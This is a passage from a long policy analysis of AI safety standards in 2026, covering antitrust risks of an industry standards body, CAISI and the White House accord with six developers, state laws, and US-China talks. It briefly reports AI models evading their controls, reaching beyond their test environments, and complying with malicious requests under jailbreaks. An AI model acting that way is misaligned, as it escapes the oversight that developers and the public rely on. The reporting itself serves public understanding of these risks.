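Competition lawyers seem to prefer something narrower than a statutory exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about the question. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a Justice Department letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One thought that a standards organisation could address safety concerns within current law. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The court rejected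 the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Chamber is a business lobby and gives no count of the answers, so the panel is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

A letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of making an illegal agreement to slow development that could harm paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Private plaintiffs who win can normally recover three times their losses. A 2004 law limits a standards body's liability to actual damages if it notifies the government and uses open, balanced procedures, but this limit doesn't cover the companies taking part. A body that three developers controlled might not qualify.

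FINRA mostly avoids antitrust problems because the SEC supervises it. The Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not apply where Congress gave the SEC authority over a practice and the agency actively supervises it. The failed executive order would therefore have given the companies a supervisor and a start towards legal protection, though an order alone cannot suspend a statute. Without either, stronger enforcement increases the antitrust risk. If the Authority expelled a small developer and cloud companies then refused to serve it, the developer could plausibly claim that its competitors had shut it out.

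### Three critics and the companies' answers

Dave Karpf mainly doubts that Amodei's embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei likens them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Without such requirements and fines, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

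He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, sitting beside Anthropic's staff and doing similar work, would eventually apply to join them. If the industry paid evaluators equally well, they would depend on the companies they were judging.

Hassabis's plan for generous industry funding solves the first half of this dilemma but makes the second half worse. Anthropic's June framework deals with this better because it bans financial ties and includes a system for assigning evaluators. Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluation, so he and Karpf now partly agree on the need for government force. The accounting profession ended up with a similar arrangement. After Enron, Congress replaced much of its self-regulation with a board that the SEC oversees, and required companies to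 fund that board through fees. This kind of industry funding is reasonably safe because no company can withhold its share.

Nick Clegg, who was Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, argued at a conference in Amsterdam in September that AI labs cannot be left to judge themselves. The Authority's reported design addresses this by having outside auditors do the judging, but a body that the labs founded would decide who could be an auditor. Meta has a similar arrangement for content moderation. It set up and funded an Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts but can only advise it on policy. Meta loosened its content rules in January 2025, and the board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily. The equivalent for AI would be an auditor who can find fault with a particular test but has no say over whether the company changes its safety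 framework.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic agree, since both want binding federal law and present industry standards as an addition to it. But Gates's point still applies until a law passes, which could take a long time, and the Authority might prolong the wait by giving legislators a reason to delay. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

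### Developers outside the group

The Authority would have no power over a company that declined to join. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not take part in the first evaluations, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding this, so its three founding companies could determine when a competitor's model counts as dangerous enough to need testing.

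Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few companies drafting them without the others and perhaps for their own benefit. The Authority could answer him by giving smaller developers and people from outside the industry real votes on its standards, though it would then lose some of the speed that makes a private body attractive.

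### Could a private American body become international?

FINRA is a poor model for an international standard because it has remained American. Private standards sometimes spread abroad through contracts. In 2006 five payment card companies founded a council to write security rules, and shops in many countries now follow them because the card networks require it. But those rules mainly bind the founders' customers, while an AI safety standard has to bind the developers who write it. The nearest equivalent would be for chip makers and cloud companies to refuse service to developers who fail the Authority's tests. But Nvidia's chief executive opposed the draft order, and Google, one of the largest cloud companies, would be enforcing the rules against its own rivals.

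A second route is through ISO and IEC, whose joint committee for information technology has a fast track for specifications already written by approved outside organisations. The Linux Foundation used it in 2020 to turn OpenChain, a specification for managing open-source licences, into ISO/IEC 5230. The same foundation hosts Appia, whose criteria OpenAI hopes will allow "national and international institutions to trust each other's work". The Authority could draft a testing method and submit it in a similar way. National bodies, including China's, would then vote on the text. An approved text would have a much stronger claim to be an international standard under WTO rules than anything the Authority issued alone, but the companies would have to accept that other countries might reject or change what was submitted.

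The nuclear industry took a third route in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, when operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo rather than putting foreign plants under INPO, and operators from different countries began to inspect one another's plants. An AI version would need Chinese and European developers among its founders, and would have to let reviewers examine safety practices without giving them access to model weights or training secrets. Peer inspection was easier for nuclear operators because a utility in Pennsylvania was not competing with one in Ukraine.

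## What does the United States government want?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect the US government to lead on standards for frontier AI. The Trump administration also wants American standards to prevail abroad, but relies mainly on exports to spread them and opposes giving any international body authority over AI. At home, it has asked developers for voluntary promises. Congress and the administration's own officials disagree about how much further to go. The main American laws on frontier developers are state laws.

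### Standards that travel with exports

The administration set out its approach in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan, as quoted in Asia Times, opens by claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. "Standards" here depend more on market share than on committees. If enough banks, hospitals and ministries run on American chips and models, other suppliers have to match American formats, even without a formal vote. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which "could become global standards" in parts of business and academic research.

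The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* sets the goal of driving adoption of American systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world". On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order to help groups of American companies export complete packages of AI technology, including chips, models, security measures and applications. A newer White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the package as running "from chips to models to standards".

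This strategy could work well for technical standards. A ministry that builds its software around one American model's programming interface will find it expensive to switch, and local suppliers have good reason to copy the interface. But exports are much less likely to determine how safe a model has to be. European customers rely heavily on American models, yet the EU still enforces its own law on the companies that make them. American developers also follow different safety policies, so countries that buy from OpenAI and Meta end up with different safety standards depending on which company they choose.

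American standards can also change with the government. The plan directed NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations outside the United States also use. A foreign regulator that relies on such a guide has no say when a new administration rewrites it.

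The plan objects to much of what international bodies have produced on AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race* quotes the plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that do not fit American values. Just Security notes that the plan also criticizes bodies such as the United Nations and alleges Chinese interference in their work. But the plan proposes that American officials argue harder inside these bodies rather than leave them. Leaving the formal standards bodies would make little sense for the United States, since an American chairs SC 42 and the American national body runs its secretariat.

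### The position at the United Nations

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He preferred cooperation between sovereign countries. Five months later, 117 countries approved the list of members for a new UN scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The panel can only assess evidence, so the United States evidently objects to more than binding rules.

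The administration does support some joint efforts. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with an AI system to verify compliance. In February 2026 the United States endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi, after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", and MeriTalk points out that this framing matches the administration's position.

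OpenAI's proposal for American leadership could fit within these limits because each government would decide for itself whether to adopt the standards. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Hassabis once suggested, could not. Amodei's coalition of democracies falls between the two because it would have no central authority but would require its members to adopt compatible rules. The administration has not adopted such rules at home.

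### CAISI and its mandate

CAISI would do most of the American work under OpenAI's plan. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to block a model's release.

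The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had for too long hidden behind national security. The statement gave CAISI these tasks:

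- help industry develop voluntary standards, and write guidelines for measuring and improving security;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for risks to national security;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden weaknesses in the latter;
- coordinate testing methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad.

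CAISI is to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control or recursive self-improvement. CAISI could still study both because the list is only illustrative, but OpenAI wants it to lead in a field that is not mentioned in its mandate.

CAISI's international task is a larger obstacle. The agency must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards, whereas OpenAI asked for standards that favour no country. A French or Indian official would be negotiating with an agency whose published instructions are to favour the United States. A useful agreement is still possible, since many people in standards bodies represent national interests, but these instructions make CAISI poorly suited to be a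 neutral convener.

### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's most direct work on standards concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI launched an initiative in February 2026 with three parts: helping industry write standards and helping the United States lead in international standards bodies, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching security and identity.

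Identity matters because a website or bank that deals with an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. NIST asked for comments on a paper about this by 2 April, and for evidence on agent security by 9 March. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the results as voluntary guidelines that will inform industry-led standards.

Such standards would help honest companies connect their agents safely. They would have done less to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because a model that is already evading its controls is unlikely to identify itself properly. The work was still far from finished by November, when Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier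 model developers* that the senators said the country had the expertise but lacked "a coordinated national strategy".

### A new name and a small budget

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, on NIST's page of the same name, is almost identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page still uses the old abbreviation above an assessment of a Chinese open-weight model.

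The new vocabulary makes writing standards awkward. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still write "AI". The official American term "super intelligence" now covers even spam filters, while OpenAI means something much narrower when it proposes limits on superintelligence. American delegates to SC 42 will also have to work with ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the term "artificial intelligence".

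CAISI's resources are a more serious problem. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If CAISI led the ten institutes on OpenAI's list, it would direct at least one with far more funding and ask all of them to trust results they might not be able to read.

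CAISI is also moving closer to the president. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but the loss of independence probably matters more for an international role, because foreign governments would have to rely on CAISI's findings about American companies.

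In October, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI models, published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. A frontier standard needs this kind of measurement. But Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, so a developer whose models might face the test has a large stake in the company that wrote it.

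### The accord of 29 September

On the day of the renaming order, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and signed a two-page agreement with six of the companies. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

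The agreement has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
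3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the design describes who should check what but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It goes further than 42001 by naming particular risks that a company should monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents during testing in which models reached beyond their test environments, so the accord's "training and deployment" should be read to include evaluation.

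Duball also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face incident, while executives pressed for faster testing. The fourth layer would be valuable in a case like that if it let worried employees and auditors reach the board without going through those executives.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text says legislators might eventually turn the measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements and specifies no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

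A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against firms that broke their published privacy policies. Courts could also weigh the accord in negligence cases, as they do with published standards. Either way, a breach would be hard to prove, because companies could satisfy such general wording in very different ways.

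### The deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to follow up the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he headed the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of three vice chairs. The group had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

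On 3 December the White House published dates for the companies' commitments, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Present a plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
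| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check against are due. Each company will write its own minimum, so there could be six American standards by February. The regular meetings might make these standards more alike, but Ferguson, who helps run the task force, has been openly wary of developers who want to coordinate.

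The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified approval. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes that the accord charts a path towards self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for this view, since the accord took effect at once, included Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and lets the companies revise their controls as they learn.

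Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, disagrees. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms of AI was through "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers, whose harms fall on the public. His criticism identifies the accord's main weakness, which is that it does not change companies' incentives. A board that receives a worrying auditor's report in the middle of a race still has to choose between safety and the company's position, and the report does not make falling behind rivals any less damaging. The accord could make these choices better informed. It would be more convincing if the companies published their auditors' findings, which none of the five deadlines requires.

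### Disagreements within Washington

The administration is less united than its public support for self-policing suggests. The White House drafted and then shelved the order on a public-private standards body. It also has the unpublished framework that Conner calls de facto licensing, and Reuters reports that CAISI helps test models under the administration's framework before deployment. If both accounts are right, the government is privately checking some developers' models while publicly asking developers to police themselves. Foreign governments could hardly evaluate or adopt an unpublished standard.

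Some members of Congress want mandatory reviews. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems, including for loss of control, and would forbid developers from deploying a system without taking part. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department runs the national laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons, so it has the secure facilities and experience with dangerous science that CAISI mostly has to borrow. OpenAI also supports compulsory testing, but would give the main role to CAISI.

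No such bill has become law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological advances had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Democrats will control the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, and Bill Gates has already asked it for a law creating a separate AI regulator. The new majority will make hearings and votes easier to arrange. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a binding federal standard before 2029 would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

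### State laws as the national default

California's governor signed the first major American law on frontier safety on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual reporting time to 72 hours.

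These laws affect developers well beyond the two states. A company generally trains one frontier model for the whole country and would gain little from a separate safety framework for customers in Texas. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in California. The laws require disclosure, but neither gives the state a general power to block a dangerous model. Duball notes that most other state work on AI deals with narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

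California's law also requires a developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The state can accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, even if it exists only as guidance. A good standard from CAISI or ISO could therefore gain some force in the United States without an act of Congress.

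The administration has tried to remove state AI laws. In 2025 it backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate defeated. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that supporters had tried to tie states' broadband money to the moratorium. The Action Plan then told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal funds, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state laws in court. Only Congress or the courts can displace a state law, so the president's opposition to federal legislation helps keep the state rules in force.

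### Washington's answer to calls for leadership

The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's request that it lead an international effort on standards. Its closest statement to a reply came in November, when the Associated Press asked about CAISI. It answered none of the specific questions but said that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

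Leadership in this sense means staying ahead of other countries. OpenAI instead asked Washington to bring other governments together, pay for much of the testing and help write rules that might sometimes inconvenience American companies. The administration has some of the means to do this. CAISI belongs to the international network of AI institutes, NIST is trying to shape standards for AI agents in international bodies, and the Treasury has discussed incident notifications with Beijing. But a wider effort would need a larger budget for CAISI, published results and a mandate that other countries could accept.

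On 3 December the White House published its deadlines for the accord, and none of them involves another country. Three days earlier, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for global cooperation on governing AI.

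## What does China want, and could it accept standards led by Washington?

None of the White House's deadlines involves another country, but the administration has been talking to China about AI risks since the spring, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China wants the United Nations and the established standards bodies to be the main venues for international standards, and in July it founded a new AI organisation in Shanghai. Beijing could probably accept some American-drafted standards, but it has good reasons to refuse a process run by an American agency.

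### What Beijing has proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Under the initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. The initiative supports standards based on broad agreement, testing AI according to its level of risk, and UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control. Two weeks later, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

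The initiative also opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures that keep other countries from developing AI. The obvious target was the American restrictions on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before.

China's action plan of July 2025 went into more detail on standards. It came out three days after America's AI Action Plan and called for national standards bodies to work through ISO, IEC and the ITU, and to speed up the writing of standards for safety, industry and ethics. The American plan relied heavily on exports to spread standards. In practice China relies on exports too, because developers abroad who build on free Chinese models also adopt Chinese formats.

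On the day of the action plan, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. None of these eight is on OpenAI's list of ten partner countries.

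WAICO's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xi called it an answer to the Global South and promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, so its first work may be training more than technical standards. That training could still affect standards elsewhere, since officials who train together in Shanghai might later vote together at ISO or the ITU. Any standards WAICO wrote would count as international under WTO rules only if the organization were open to every WTO member.

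WAICO is outside the UN system, which is somewhat at odds with the 2023 initiative. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, so he evidently does not regard it as a rival. But China has more influence over an organisation it founded and hosts than over the UN. Beijing's support for the UN is probably sincere, within limits, because developing countries have a majority there and often side with China on technology and sovereignty.

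### Standards at home

Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, which makes them what the WTO calls technical regulations. Those with the prefix GB/T are recommended. One GB standard, in force since September 2025, specifies how providers must label AI-generated content.

China also checks AI services before release, which the US government does only by agreement with developers. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

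In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out what the assessment involves. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. In two separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of legitimate questions. A recommended national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

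Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these are performance standards with numbers. But most of what they measure has little to do with frontier safety. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of privacy. A model could pass by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do little about a model that a company uses internally or that foreigners download.

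TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to the concerns of OpenAI and Anthropic. The first version, from September 2024, covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility of AI escaping human control. A second version a year later paid more attention to open-source models and to grading risks by severity. However, the framework is guidance and does not set a capability level at which a developer must stop.

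In 2024 the Chinese government set targets to create more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and to participate in at least 20 international ones. These targets measure activity rather than influence, since a country can take part in developing a standard without changing much of it.

### China inside the standards bodies

China has long experience in ISO, the IEC and the ITU, and Chinese nationals have led all three. Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022, and Zhao Houlin ran the ITU from 2015 to 2022. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing, and a Chinese expert convenes its working group on computational methods.

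China adopts standards as well as writing them. A 2021 national strategy aimed to convert more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025, and in 2024 China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard. A committee with an American chair developed 42001, so Beijing evidently does not object to every form of American leadership.

China's interest in standards bodies such as the ITU is partly commercial, as America's is. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU. This worried human rights groups, partly because developing countries often turn ITU standards into policy.

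### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, a Beijing developer, was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, but Zhipu does not appear to have done so by then. In January 2025, the US government added Zhipu to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Washington gave military reasons, but the listing did little to encourage other Chinese companies to sign international commitments.

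More Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, agreed to commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models adversarially before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their methods. The pledge resembles Western ones in most respects, but it is weaker than the Seoul text because signatories don't have to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

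The idea of such a level still has Chinese supporters. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. An American and a Chinese laboratory would therefore have existing work to build on if their governments let them compare thresholds.

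Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all released powerful open-weight models, which complicates any international scheme. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that users could get around the model's safeguards and that further training could weaken them. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described Chinese models on *The Axios Show* as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails", and available to import anywhere.

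"Without guardrails" is an exaggeration, since these models usually have some safety training, but they do make standards harder to enforce. If the United States and its partners bound only their own developers, anyone could still download a capable Chinese model. A developer also cannot see most uses of the weights it releases. If criminals in a third country used Alibaba's model in an attack, Alibaba and Beijing might learn about it after the victim did, and would have nothing to report in advance.

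Foreign institutes can test China's open-weight models without anyone's permission. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese institutes cannot examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models in the same way. A shared testing scheme would therefore require more of the American companies than people in Washington may expect.

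### The talks of 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, with little visible result. The current round began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, where the two sides agreed to discuss safety protocols for AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. But AI was a minor subject at the summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

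The talks became more specific in September. On 16 September Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*, Axios). That weekend he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

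China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade officials meet often and can reach their leaders quickly, but they do not test models, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks on safety.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House during his visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. This was not quite the position Trump had attributed to China hours before the summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

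The two governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese one has "AI". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference in wording is small, but it suggests how hard it could be to agree on a definition of an incident.

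On 28 September Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). But Trump has said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Bessent said in an interview Axios published on 3 October that he planned to propose a notification process, although both governments had already announced a channel. Presumably they had agreed on the idea but still had to work out how it would operate.

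Bessent was more ambitious at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He hoped the two sides would exchange norms for testing large models as well as build the channel, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he also wanted to discuss human oversight and how to assess models before deployment. These subjects overlap a good deal with OpenAI's September proposal, but Bessent was raising them with China, which OpenAI's list had left out.

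On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology. Xinhua's account mentions neither minimum guardrails nor the incident channel.

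On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place. In the article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from sharing warnings to setting requirements, which is much harder.

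### A hotline, a method and a threshold

The talks have touched on three things. A hotline lets one government warn another. A shared measurement method lets both test a model the same way and get comparable results. A shared safety threshold sets the result at which a developer must stop or add safeguards.

| | What the two sides must agree | What they must reveal | Do they need a common standard-setter? |
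|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Who answers, and roughly what is worth reporting | Some facts about an incident | No |
| Measurement method | The test, how to run it and how to score it | Test designs and at least some results | Not strictly, but someone has to maintain the common text |
| Safety threshold | How much risk is acceptable, and what happens above that level | Enough for each side to check the other's developers | Not for two countries; probably for many |

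With a hotline, each government can decide for itself what to report, though a common scale of severity would help. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds no public information on who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert. Staffing may matter more than definitions. Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

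For AI testing methods, the United States and China already have a model in ordinary measurement. Their national laboratories, including NIST, take part in international exercises in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. A treaty organisation near Paris, led by neither Washington nor Beijing, coordinates this work. Sharing AI tests is riskier than sharing measurements of mass or voltage, because a good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons contains information about making them. The two countries could begin by testing something less dangerous, such as whether an AI agent stops when told to.

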